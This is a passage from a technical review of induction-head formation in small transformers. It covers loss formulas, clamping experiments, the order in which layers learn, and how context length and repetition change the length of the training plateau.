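To see where the jump comes from, Reddy simplified the classifier as well and wrote the loss as a formula. The formula also has three parameters, but they are not the same three as before. Here $p$ is the strength of previous-token attention, $m$ is the strength of matching, and $s$ measures how well the classifier's internal vector for each label lines up with the label's embedding. For one matching pair per context, the loss is

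$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z = \frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,s, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,s, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p+N}.$$

The fraction in $y$ is the attention that a label pays to the item before it. Multiplying this fraction by $m$ gives the score that determines how much attention the query pays to the correct label. The classifier then turns the result into a prediction. Here, $z$ measures the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ measures its lead over the absent ones. So $p$ is inside one exponential, whose output is inside a second, whose output is inside a third. Reddy calls these nested logits and attributes the cliff in the loss to them.

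The effect of each part depends on the others. At $s=50$ and $p=m=0$, the formula gives the correct label a probability of 11%. Raising $p$ to 5 directs 95% of each label's attention to its own item, but the probability stays at 11% because the query doesn't use that information without matching ($m=0$). Raising $m$ to 1 while leaving $p$ at 0 gives 15%, and raising both gives 89%. With the same attention but $s=1$, the probability is only 3.5%, hardly better than guessing among 32 labels.

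At the start, with all three parameters at zero, only $s$ has a gradient. Its size is

$$\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)} = \frac{24}{32 \times 17} \approx 0.044.$$

The gradient on $m$ is zero until $s$ has grown, and the gradient on $p$ is zero until both $s$ and $m$ have. Training therefore begins by improving the classifier, which lowers the loss from $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ towards $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ as the model learns to exclude labels that aren't in the context. This is slow, but it makes the loss more and more sensitive to $m$ and $p$, which then grow quickly. Gradient descent on the formula reproduces the slow phase and the sudden drop. (The number of pairs $N$ appears in several denominators, so longer contexts weaken these early gradients.)

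The formula also predicts that the network has nothing to learn in the slow phase when $L=N$ and every context contains every label once. Picking a label from the context is then no better than guessing, so the initial gradient on $s$ disappears. The origin becomes a saddle from which one path leads to the induction head and another to a poor solution. When Reddy trained the reduced network with $L=N=8$, two of the six seeds found the in-context solution, and four drifted slowly to a worse one. The full network also learned reliably only when there were more labels than pairs.

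In this task, the slow phase prepares the classifier. Many language models use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. Reddy notes that this practice, called weight tying, could make the slow phase unnecessary by aligning the classifier with the labels from the start. His formula leaves out gradient noise and the irrelevant information that the query picks up from the items, so it explains the shape of the curve better than its exact length.

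### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Reddy's progress measures show which quantities change together, but not whether one holds back another. Singh and colleagues instead made chosen parts of the circuit work perfectly from the start of training and let the network learn the rest, a method they call clamping. They applied it to their two-pair matching task, using a network with a single active head in the second layer.

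Clamping means overwriting activations, the numbers a network computes for a given input, while gradients still flow through the remaining parts. Fixing the weights was a poor substitute for clamping. A new network given the first layer of a fully trained one learned much faster if the two had started from the same random seed than if they hadn't. Different trained networks put the copied information in different directions of the residual stream, so even with a ready-made previous-token head, the second layer still has to learn where to read it.

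The circuit can be divided into three sub-circuits: the first layer, matching in the second layer, and copying, which moves the matched label to the output. The table gives the result of each clamp.

| Supplied in advance | Still to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three sub-circuits | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Previous-token attention only | Rest of the first layer, matching, copying | Similar plateau and drop |
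| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline, no plateau |

Singh and colleagues give these durations in "iterations", which almost certainly means training sequences, not updates. Their standard runs used a million sequences in batches of 32, or about 31,000 updates, so a drop could not have lasted 200,000 updates.

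The pattern agrees with the multiplication argument. The loss drops suddenly when two or three sub-circuits are still to be learned, with almost no sudden drop when only one is left. The evidence is weakest for the first layer, because none of the reported clamps leaves it as the only part to learn. The claim that it would also improve smoothly is an inference from the other two sub-circuits.

Perfect previous-token attention makes little difference on its own, although researchers often use it to track how an induction head is forming. The first layer must also copy the content, and the second layer must use it. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning. Singh and colleagues suspect that first-layer heads that don't attend to the previous token normally help copy labels. In their trained network, removing the five such heads while holding the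 second layer's attention fixed cut accuracy to 34%.

In the table, the drop is shortest when copying is supplied, but this doesn't show that copying matters most to the drop's speed, because the clamps help by different amounts. The copying clamp gives a score of minus one billion to every label outside the context, so the network starts out choosing between two labels and doesn't have to learn to ignore the other three. The first-layer clamp also makes the second layer's job easier by keeping apart two kinds of information that a normal network stores together. The durations in the table cover only the drop, not the wait before it.

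Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the limiting part depends on the data, because more classes slow matching and more labels slow copying. Each sub-circuit also forms much faster on its own than the full circuit does. Much of the delay therefore comes from having to learn several parts at once, rather than from any one of them.

Another of their experiments tests the multiplication argument more directly. They clamped one second-layer head to an imperfect matching pattern and varied its strength. At strength 0.4, for example, the head puts 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. As the strength fell from 1 to 0, the loss curve changed gradually from a fast exponential decline to a slower one and then to the usual plateau and drop. Copying can therefore be learned before matching is perfect, because partial matching already gives it a usable gradient. Better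 matching gives it a larger one.

At strength −1, where the head attends only to the wrong label, learning became smooth again. The network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Copying seems to require attention that reliably distinguishes the two labels, whichever one the head attends to.

Clamping also shows how progress measures can mislead. Singh and colleagues took snapshots from ordinary training, made matching perfect in each one, and measured the loss to see how far copying had developed. By this measure, copying appeared suddenly. When they clamped matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly. Copying appeared suddenly in the ordinary run because it depended on matching, which is easy to miss from snapshots alone. The two measures that jump together in Reddy's network may mislead in the same way.

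### Which part comes first?

If the parts depend on one another, published accounts seem to disagree about which one training starts with. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti and colleagues, 2023) uses sequences from one fixed Markov chain, except that the symbol following each of certain trigger symbols stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences. Edelman and colleagues cite it for the observation that the second layer may form first, and they find the same order in a minimal model of their own Markov chain task.

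Two other papers prove results in which the first layer learns before the second. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani and colleagues, 2024) covers chains in which each symbol depends on at most one earlier symbol. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to symbols that depend on several earlier ones, using a network with an extra component between the attention layers that selects which earlier symbols to compare.

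| Source | Order | Where the order comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Classifier, then matching and previous-token attention | Gradient descent on the simplified loss, all parameters free |
| Bietti and colleagues | Second layer, then first | Observed during training |
| Edelman and colleagues | Second layer, then first | Calculated for two gradient steps in a minimal model |
| Nichani and colleagues | First layer, then second | Imposed training stages |
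| Chen and colleagues | Selection, then first layer, then strength of the second | Imposed training stages |

Chen and colleagues train one group of parameters at a time and hold the others fixed. In the first stage, the weight on the most informative set of earlier symbols grows exponentially relative to the other sets. In the second, each relevant first-layer head learns to copy one of those symbols, with an error that shrinks polynomially. In the third, the second layer's attention sharpens as the single number that controls it becomes large. They chose these stages mainly to make the mathematics manageable, and they report similar convergence in experiments that train the whole model at once. The theorem shows that gradient flow can build the circuit in this order, but not that a network trained all at once would follow the same order.

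The proof also depends on its starting conditions. Each first-layer head starts out attending slightly more to its own assigned position than to the others, so training doesn't have to determine which head copies which position. The second layer's strength must start small but above zero. If it were zero, the second layer would attend evenly to every position regardless of what the earlier parts computed, so those parts would get no gradient.

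The disagreement over whether the second layer learns first or last is smaller than it looks in the table, because the second layer has different things to learn in these models. In the network that Chen and colleagues study, the second layer compares symbols with a fixed operation that gives identical symbols a higher score from the start, so it only has to learn the operation's strength. In Edelman and colleagues' minimal model, the second layer starts by treating all pairs of symbols alike and has to learn to match each symbol with itself.

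Edelman and colleagues work out the first two gradient steps for a chain with two symbols. After the first step, the second-layer entries that match a symbol with itself have grown about four times as much as the entries that match it with the other symbol, so this layer is already moving in the right direction. The first layer has learned almost nothing useful. In the leading term, its weight on looking $j-1$ positions back grows in proportion to

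$$\frac{(t-j+1)(t-j+2)}{2},$$

where $t$ is the sequence length. For $t=100$, this is 5,050 for the current symbol and 4,950 for the previous one. The first step therefore pushes the first layer slightly towards the wrong position. Only after the second step, when the partly formed second layer affects the gradient, does the previous position become dominant.

This calculation lets both layers change and doesn't fix which one learns first. The proof that training reaches the full solution is more artificial, because it uses specially chosen learning rates and switches to especially informative chains for the second step. Edelman and colleagues say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in the full transformers.

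In the minimal model, the second gradient step strengthens attention to the positions 1, 3, 5 and so on back, although only the immediately preceding position is useful. The first layers of the trained transformers show the same alternating pattern shortly before the loss drops. The final circuit doesn't need this pattern, so its appearance in both is reasonable evidence that the minimal model captures part of what happens in the larger network.

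When researchers train all the parts of a small model together, the parts nearest the output tend to change first. The multiplication argument suggests that this is because a classifier or a second layer can lower the loss a little using a crude average of the context, whereas a previous-token head contributes only through the layers above it. Reddy's progress measures for his full network can't confirm this order for the two attention layers, because both changed at the jump.

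### Simpler solutions

During the plateau, a network usually uses a strategy that is simpler than induction but better than guessing. When Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on their Markov chain task, it first gave every symbol the same probability. It then quickly switched to predicting from single-token counts, which ignore order, and kept doing so for a long time, with its loss close to the best this strategy can achieve. When the loss dropped a second time, its predictions shifted from single-token counts towards pair counts, which a statistical induction head computes.

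Training goes through more steps in harder tasks. When each symbol depended on the two before it, a transformer with three heads per layer first predicted every symbol with equal probability, then used counts of single symbols, then of pairs, and finally of three-symbol sequences. Long plateaus separated these four stages.

The simple strategy could be a useful step towards the better one, a harmless by-product or an obstacle. To find out which, Edelman and colleagues varied how informative single-token counts were. At one extreme, a chain with two symbols switches between them with probability 0.9 at every step. Both symbols are equally common, so counting them is useless, but the current symbol predicts the next one well. At the other extreme, the next symbol is the first of the two with probability 0.9, whatever came before. Counting is then the best possible strategy, so an induction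 head cannot improve on it.

They trained transformers on a range of distributions between these two extremes and tested every transformer on the original chains. Those trained on data that made single-token counts uninformative learned much faster and had no long plateau. This is their main evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one.

The minimal model suggests how single-token counts could delay the head. The model computes exactly these counts if the second layer still treats all pairs of symbols alike and the first layer attends mostly to the current position. As the calculation above showed, the first gradient step pushes the first layer towards that arrangement. When single-token counts carry no information, the first step no longer produces a strong preference for the current position, so later training has less to undo.

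The evidence that the simpler solution delays the induction head is good but not conclusive. Changing the chains removes the benefit of counting single tokens, but it can also make the current symbol a better predictor of the next one, and a stronger signal for the induction head would speed up learning by itself. The minimal model also relies on single-token counts briefly or not at all, although it can represent them. Edelman and colleagues say only that they believe a similar mechanism produces the long plateau in full transformers, and that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one.

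Reddy's results suggest the opposite. When he made the simple strategy useless by putting every label in every context, the induction head never formed in most seeds. He also reduced the number of labels from 32 to 8 in that experiment, which may have contributed to the failure, but his formula predicts the failure from the missing gradient on the classifier.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of a simple strategy depends on whether it trains something the induction circuit will reuse. Choosing a random label from the context trains the classifier, which the final circuit needs. Counting single tokens pushes the first layer to look at the current position, but the final circuit needs that layer to look one position back. Singh and colleagues' copying clamp fits this account, since it excludes labels absent from the context from the start, and the plateau is then shorter and the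 drop faster.

This reconciliation is inferred from three different tasks. A more direct test would keep the training data fixed and prevent the first layer from attending to the current position early in training. If the single-token strategy delays the induction head by drawing the first layer's attention to the current position, this change should shorten the plateau. If the plateau stayed the same length, the faster learning on Edelman and colleagues' altered chains would more likely come from the stronger signal in pairs of symbols.

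## How does context length change the formation time in small models?

If the plateau comes from parts that start weak and multiply together, anything that makes them weaker at the start should lengthen it. A longer context does this because an untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly, so the one position that matters gets a smaller share. Longer contexts do delay induction heads in small models, often steeply, but in Aoyama and colleagues' language models they mostly reduced the number of updates needed for the heads to form. Two papers from 2025 derive the delay mathematically, one for a complete induction circuit and one for a single attention layer.

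### From thousands of weights to three

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses in-context classification with $N$ item-label pairs, one of which contains the query item. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the model can solve the task only by copying the label from the context. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped. The first layer has to learn to use these vectors to match each label to its item.

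The network has two attention layers of one head each and a linear output layer. With vectors of length $D$, it has $28D^2$ weights, or 7,168 at $D=16$. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large $D$ and $N$ are. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the exact expected loss instead of a sample, and that the data are isotropic, meaning they look the same from every direction.

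The argument relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items and labels together doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it can't change the expected gradient. A block of weights that compares one item with another is unchanged by every rotation only if it is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it has one free parameter, the strength of the comparison. Blocks that compare position vectors have two, one for identical vectors and one for swapped halves. Blocks that mix content with position must be zero. The first layer therefore has three free parameters, the second has twelve and the output has four. All-zero weights have this form, and each training step preserves it.

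Muşat and colleagues found by experiment, not by proof, that three of the 19 numbers are enough. When they trained the whole network, three numbers grew much larger than the rest, and the loss dropped as they grew. When they trained only those three and held the other 16 at zero, the curves were nearly the same and the drop came slightly earlier. These three correspond to the parameters in Reddy's formula. Reddy chose his parameters by hand, whereas these three emerge from gradient descent on ordinary weight matrices.

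### Why the wait grows with the square of the context

As in Reddy's formula, let $p$ be the strength of previous-token attention and $m$ the strength of matching. Let $g$ be the strength with which the output layer passes on what the second layer retrieves. To get exact equations, Muşat and colleagues further assume that only these three numbers change and that training follows gradient flow. In their setup, all vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so a match scores 1 and a mismatch exactly 0. No position attends to itself, and the query always repeats the item of the last pair.

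The label of the queried item then pays attention $f$ to its own item in the first layer, and the query pays attention $A$ to that label in the second:

$$f = \frac{e^p}{e^p+2N-2}, \qquad A = \frac{e^{mf}}{e^{mf}+2N-1}.$$

The loss, rearranged from their formula, is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-gA)^2 + \frac{g^2(1-A)^2}{2N-1}.$$

The first term is the missing part of the correct label, and the second is the interference from the other $2N-1$ vectors in the context.

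At the start $p=m=g=0$ and $A=1/(2N)$. Only $g$ has a gradient, because even an untrained second layer returns the average of the context, which contains a little of the correct label. Its equation is

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \frac{1-g}{N},$$

so $g$ reaches one half at about $0.69N$. This barely helps, since the loss falls only from 1 to $1-1/(2N)$, or 0.97 for 16 pairs. The network then sits on the plateau.

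Matching comes next, and the length of the context weakens its gradient twice. The first layer still attends evenly, so it has copied only about $1/(2N)$ of the item into the label's position. A small increase in $m$ therefore raises the label's score by only $1/(2N)$ of that increase. The second layer also attends evenly, so a rise in the score changes the label's share of attention by only about $1/(2N)$ of the rise. The two factors multiply, and for large $N$

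$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx \frac{g\,e^p}{2N^2}.$$

Previous-token attention comes last because, as in Reddy's formula, its gradient is zero while $m$ is zero. In this regime

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx m\,\frac{dm}{dt},$$

which gives $p \approx m^2/2$.

Muşat and colleagues count a number as having emerged when it first reaches one half, and the induction head as having emerged when all three numbers have. They prove that for long contexts the output always emerges first, then matching, then previous-token attention. The first takes a time proportional to $N$, and the other two take a time proportional to $N^2$. Solving the approximate equations above gives about $0.96N^2$ for matching ($m$) and $1.7N^2$ for previous-token attention ($p$). With 100 pairs, the three times are roughly 70, 10,000 and 17,000. Unlike the proofs with imposed stages, this one lets all three numbers change at once, so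 it shows that training itself produces this order, at least in this reduced model.

By this definition, the head forms very early. With 16 pairs, when $p$ reaches one half, the query gives the correct label 3.3% of its attention, compared with 3.1% if attention were spread evenly, and the loss is still on the plateau. But $m$ grows in proportion to $e^p$, so from then on $p$ and $m$ rapidly increase each other. In the approximate equations, both blow up at a time of about $2.5N^2$, which is when the loss drops. The quadratic scaling therefore doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

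Muşat and colleagues trained the three-number model under the assumptions of the theorem and measured emergence times for a range of $N$, using a lower threshold of 0.1 for $m$ and $p$. The times followed a quadratic curve, which agreed with the theorem, but the researchers did not fit an exponent. They also did not measure how the time grows with $N$ in the network with all its weights free, so the simulations check the algebra but don't test whether the result carries over from the reduced model to a real transformer.

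Time in these equations corresponds to the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. At a fixed batch size, the number of training tokens needed for induction heads to form would grow with $N^3$.

### One relevant token among many

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) start from a simpler problem with no induction head in *The emergence of sparse attention*. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors of dimension $d$, and the target is a fixed linear function $W^*$ of the last one. The model takes a weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by a matrix $W$. The attention scores that set the weights are free parameters that don't depend on the input. The model has to learn $W^*$ and to ignore every vector but the last.

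If the scores start equal and $W$ starts at zero, two numbers describe the whole of training. One is $w$, which measures how far $W$ has grown in the direction of $W^*$. The other is the gap $\Delta$ between the last vector's attention score and the score of the others. The attention to the last vector is $\alpha = 1/(1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta})$. Let $r = \sqrt d-\alpha w$ be the part of the target that the output still misses. Rearranged, the equations of Zucchet and colleagues for gradient flow are

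$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left[\alpha r - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\,w\right],$$

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left[r + \frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\,w\right].$$

In each bracket the term with $r$ is the signal from the relevant vector, and the other term comes from the irrelevant ones.

Both signals contain the factor $\alpha$, which is $1/T$ at the start. The matrix learns slowly because the relevant vector makes up only $1/T$ of the average it receives. Attention learns slowly because raising one score out of $T$ equal ones shifts only about $1/T$ as much attention. It also needs $w$ to be above zero, since while $W$ is zero the output is zero wherever the model attends. Near the start the equations reduce to

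$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+\Delta}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

So $w$ moves first, $\Delta$ follows, and each then speeds up the other. From this linear version Zucchet and colleagues calculate the time for the loss to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$:

$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d\right).$$

Simulations of the toy model with one relevant vector closely match the factor $T\sqrt d$, with a fitted plateau length of $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$. The logarithm is probably an artefact of the linear approximation, which doesn't capture how sharply attention responds once the gap opens. If $\alpha$ grows as $e^\Delta/T$, the equations diverge after about $1.25\,T\sqrt d$, with no logarithm. For $T=4096$ and $d=64$, this gives 41,000 and the fitted law gives 44,000, but the linear formula with $\varepsilon=0.8$ gives 178,000.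 The linear formula is therefore more useful for estimating how the plateau length scales than for estimating the length itself.

The runaway growth is the same as in the induction circuit, but the number of layers whose attention starts out spread evenly is different. One such layer contributes a factor of the context length to the formation time, and two contribute its square.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained real transformers on this task, putting the relevant vector at a random position and marking it. The sharp drop remained, but the exponent changed. With two layers, four heads and the Adam optimizer, the plateau grew as $T^{0.80}$. In single-layer, single-head models, it grew as $T^{1.07}$ under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), close to the theory, and as $T^{0.57}$ under Adam. Keeping the relevant vector at the same position throughout training lowered the exponent to about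 0.3, since the model could then find it by position alone.

### Associative recall in a trained transformer

For an actual induction head, Zucchet and colleagues turned to associative recall. They trained four-layer transformers with Adam on contexts in which the queried key appeared once, and counted the updates until accuracy reached 5%. The fitted law is

$$U_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\,V^{0.79}\,N^{2.25},$$

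where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $N$ the number of pairs, with an $R^2$ of 0.982 over three seeds per setting. Doubling the pairs multiplies the wait by $2^{2.25}$, or about 4.8. With a vocabulary of 256, the law gives some 22,500 updates for 16 pairs and 107,000 for 32. (The vocabulary exponent is a separate matter.)

The loss drops only once, although the model needs two attention layers to solve the task. In the run whose attention Zucchet and colleagues plotted, the third layer learned to attend from the value to its key at the same time as the fourth learned to attend from the query to the value. They hypothesize that each layer adds to the exponent, which would explain why the exponent is so much higher than in the regression task. This is supported by Muşat and colleagues' derivation, in which each layer with evenly spread attention contributes exactly one factor of $1/N$.

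The exponent of 2.25 measured in a trained transformer is weaker evidence for the theorem, which gives 2, than the close match suggests. One reason is that Adam roughly halved the exponent in the single-layer regression models. If it did the same here, a theory that gives 2 for plain gradient descent should correspond to a measured exponent nearer 1.

The second reason is that Zucchet and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, between 0.00001 and 0.0001, because large vocabularies and long contexts needed smaller values. Some of the growth with $N$ may therefore come from smaller learning rates, which need more steps to cover the same distance. The theory uses a fixed learning rate, so it doesn't include this effect.

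The third is the 5% threshold. A model that has only learned to pick one of the context's $N$ values at random is right $1/N$ of the time, so with fewer than 20 pairs it passes the threshold without an induction head. If the fit includes any such settings, they would make formation look too fast in short contexts and push the exponent up. The waits differ so much between settings that none of this puts the direction of the effect in doubt, but I would not rely on the second digit of 2.25 to tell us about induction heads.

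### The assumptions that matter most

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a weaker dependence on context length in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, where they analysed statistical induction heads on Markov chains with ten symbols. When they reduced a two-layer transformer to eight parameters plus its position biases, the formation time grew only as $T/\log T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. Doubling the sequence length from 512 to 1,024 multiplies this formation time by 1.8, compared with 4 under the square law.

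The main reason is that the useful positions don't get rarer as the sequence gets longer. In a chain with ten symbols, the current symbol has occurred about $T/10$ times, so a second layer that spreads its attention evenly already gives about a tenth of it to the positions it needs. Only the first layer's share of attention on the position it needs shrinks with length. The square in Muşat and colleagues' theorem therefore depends on the answer appearing exactly once.

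The logarithm comes from early positions. The third symbol in a sequence has only two predecessors, so even an untrained first layer copies a large part of each into it, while the thousandth symbol receives almost nothing from any one predecessor. Position $i$ contributes about $1/i$ to the gradient on matching, and these contributions add up to about $\log T$. Muşat and colleagues exclude this effect by always querying the last pair, where the copied signal is weakest. If the query could refer to any pair with equal probability, then by the same calculation the initial gradient on matching would be about $\ln N + 1$ times as large, or 5.6 times for 100 pairs, and the formation time would probably grow as $N^2/\log N$.

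Scoring only the final prediction matters more. Gibson and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict every symbol learns from contexts of all lengths, so its gradient is an average over short and long ones. In their theory, this changes the formation time to about $2T/(\log T)^2$. The effect would be larger for item-label pairs. Averaging gradients of $1/(2n^2)$ over contexts of $n=1$ to $N$ pairs gives about $0.8/N$, because the shortest contexts dominate. The head would then begin to form after a time proportional to $N$ instead of $N^2$. This is only a calculation from the early equations, but it suggests that one of the two factors of $N$ comes from measuring the loss only at the final prediction.

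Gibson and colleagues confirmed their scaling in transformers trained with SGD and relative position biases. Formation times deviated from it under other optimizers and position encodings. The table lists the results for small models.

| Task and model | Source | Training | Growth of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-label pairs, three parameters | Muşat and colleagues | Gradient flow | $N^2$ |
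| Associative recall, four layers | Zucchet and colleagues | Adam | $N^{2.25}$ |
| One relevant vector, toy model | Zucchet and colleagues | Gradient descent | $T^{0.99}$ |
| One relevant vector, one layer | Zucchet and colleagues | SGD | $T^{1.07}$ |
| One relevant vector, one layer | Zucchet and colleagues | Adam | $T^{0.57}$ |
| One relevant vector, two layers | Zucchet and colleagues | Adam | $T^{0.80}$ |
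| Markov chains, two layers | Gibson and colleagues | SGD | $T/\log T$ |

Whether a longer context speeds up learning depends on what the context contains. In all these tasks, extra context is purely a distraction, or nearly so, but in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) it can also carry information. The models in that paper learn from successive states of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step under a local rule. Longer rows lengthened the plateau. Showing more successive states first shortened it, because the model had more evidence about the rule, and then lengthened it again as the context grew.

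### Effective context length

Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness might speed up induction heads by shortening the *effective* context, since a repeated item is closer and easier to find. The same phrase has an exact meaning in Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*. They study in-context linear regression, where the model sees $\ell$ examples of a noisy linear rule and predicts the answer to a new one. If neighbouring examples resemble each other but the query is independent of them, a simplified attention model makes the same error as it would on a shorter context of independent examples, with length

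$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell.$$

Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise, and $k_2$ measures how strongly the examples are correlated (1 if they are independent). With $\rho=0.5$ and $k_2=2$, 100 correlated examples are equivalent to 60 independent ones.

The formula of Letey and colleagues gives the error of a model whose parameters are already at their fitted optimum, not the time training takes to get there. Putting the effective context length into the square law therefore would not show that correlated text forms induction heads in 36% of the time. A shorter effective context also hurts the model in their setting, because it has less to learn the rule from, whereas in the setting of Muşat and colleagues it would speed up formation. The regression task of Letey and colleagues also has no single position to find, because every example carries some evidence about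 the rule.

Their second result is closer to recall, in which the query always repeats something in the context. The error fell when the query was correlated with the examples before it, and it fell much further with ordinary softmax attention than with linear attention, which can't concentrate on a few positions in the same way. This is a reason to expect repetition to help a trained model, but measuring how much it shortens training would require experiments that vary the repetition directly.

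## Do repetition and burstiness bring formation forward?

Words in ordinary writing repeat in clusters. A surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur ten times on one page. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, proposed that this burstiness is one reason transformers learn to use their context. Later studies of repetition and induction heads build on their experiments, although the original experiments mostly concern whether a network learns to use its context, not when it does so.

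### Copying against memorising

Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to classify handwritten characters, with eight image-label pairs per context and usually about 1,600 classes. Each class kept its label throughout training, so the model could predict the label either by copying it from the context or by memorising it. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label didn't work. In the other sequences, the query's class appeared in the context only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers varied the share of bursty sequences but kept three copies of the query's class in each one.

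They then gave the networks two tests. The first used characters absent from training, with newly assigned labels. The context contained four examples of each of two classes, so chance accuracy was 50%. The second used characters from training but left the query's class out of the context, so the network had to rely on a label learned in training, and chance accuracy was 1 in 1,600. As the share of bursty sequences rose, accuracy rose on the first test and fell on the second. Some networks did well on the first test early in training, then got worse as they memorised more labels.

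Low accuracy on new characters doesn't show that induction heads formed late. Memorising may have made the heads unnecessary, and Chan and colleagues did not measure when they formed.

Two of their other experiments suggest that much of the effect comes from weakening memorisation. One gave each class several possible labels but used only one of them within any sequence. The other made the images within each class more varied. Neither change adds copies of the query's class to the context, but both made the networks better at learning from context. More varied images made both memorising and learning from context harder, but had a larger effect on memorising. Bursty sequences may work partly in the same way, because storing the answer helps little when the network can copy it.

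Reddy found the same trade-off in his small attention network, where he could vary the number of copies $B$ itself. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), which builds on his task, the number of pairs $N$ is a multiple of $B$, so eight pairs can hold eight classes once each, four classes twice or two classes four times. Higher burstiness again favoured copying over memorising. This sweep, too, is mainly evidence about which strategy the network adopts.

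Reddy's simplified loss can be extended to give a rough prediction about timing. His formula covers one matching pair per context. If every class in the context appears $B$ times instead, the initial gradient on the classifier becomes

$$\frac{BL-N}{L(2N+1)},$$

where $L$ is the number of possible labels. With $N=8$ and $L=32$, this is 0.044 at $B=1$ and 0.22 at $B=4$, so the slow phase should be considerably shorter with four copies. Once the network has learned to ignore absent labels, the gradient on matching is roughly proportional to $B(1-B/N)$. This is 0.875 at $B=1$ and 2 at $B=4$, but zero at $B=8$, where every label in the context is correct and the network has nothing to match. By this calculation, repetition brings the induction head forward up to a point and then removes the need for one.

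### Several copies in one context

Zucchet and colleagues measured timing directly. In their toy model, which has to find one relevant vector among $T$, they let the relevant vector appear $B$ times, always in the same positions. Attention that starts out evenly spread then gives these positions a share of $B/T$ instead of $1/T$, so near the start of training the equations are the same as without repetition, with $T$ replaced by $T/B$. Four copies in a context of 4,096 vectors should therefore give the same plateau as one copy in a context of 1,024. Simulations agree closely, with a fitted plateau length of

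$$1.51\,T^{0.99}\,B^{-0.99}\,d^{0.49}.$$

For $T=4096$ and $d=64$, raising $B$ from 1 to 4 shortens the plateau from about 44,000 to 11,000.

For a two-layer transformer trained with Adam on the same kind of task, Zucchet and colleagues fitted a single exponent of 0.80 to the ratio $T/B$, so four copies shorten the plateau about threefold. The fit is good ($R^2=0.995$), so the ratio is a reasonable summary, but with only one exponent the fit doesn't test whether doubling the copies exactly offsets doubling the context.

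Their associative recall task is closer to what an induction head does. The queried key appeared $B$ times on average during training, and the test contexts contained no repetition. Repetition within the context made models learn to recall up to about four times sooner.

They did not fit an exponent for $B$ in this task. Without repetition, the wait for the induction circuit to form grew as $N^{2.25}$. Doubling the copies would probably cut that wait by less than the factor of 4.8 that comes from replacing $N$ with $N/B$. Extra copies of the queried pair give the second layer more places to find the answer, but each value still has only one key directly before it, and the first layer has to find that key among just as many tokens. Extra copies would therefore mainly reduce the second layer's factor of $N$ in the square law that Muşat and colleagues derived for contexts without repetition,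 so doubling the copies would roughly halve the wait.

Zucchet and colleagues argue that this speed-up explains why burstiness favours copying over memorising, since an induction head that forms sooner has a head start. This is plausible, but their recall task can't test it, because memorising never works there. Moreover, Chan and colleagues varied the share of sequences that contain any repetition, rather than the number of copies in each.

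Too much repetition lets the network succeed without an induction head. In the recall task, the network can output the most common value whenever the queried key appears at least twice, because every other key appears at most once. Heavy repetition kept speeding up learning on the training data but led to poor accuracy on contexts without repetition. Chan and colleagues blocked the most-common-value shortcut in their task by including a second repeated class.

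With a lot of repetition, test accuracy began to rise again late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the few training contexts that still contained the key only once. In their sampling procedure, the queried pair fills each of the $N$ places with probability $B/N$. With 32 pairs, about 27% of contexts contain the key exactly once at $B=2$, but only about 0.1% do at $B=8$. Training at $B=8$ therefore rarely includes a case where the shortcut fails but the answer is still in the context.

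### The same item in many contexts

Repetition can also occur across training samples, as when the same person's biography appears in many documents. In the toy model, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with one fixed vector $\tilde x$ in a fraction $p$ of the samples. This adds no copies within any context, so the relevant vector still starts with $1/T$ of the attention.

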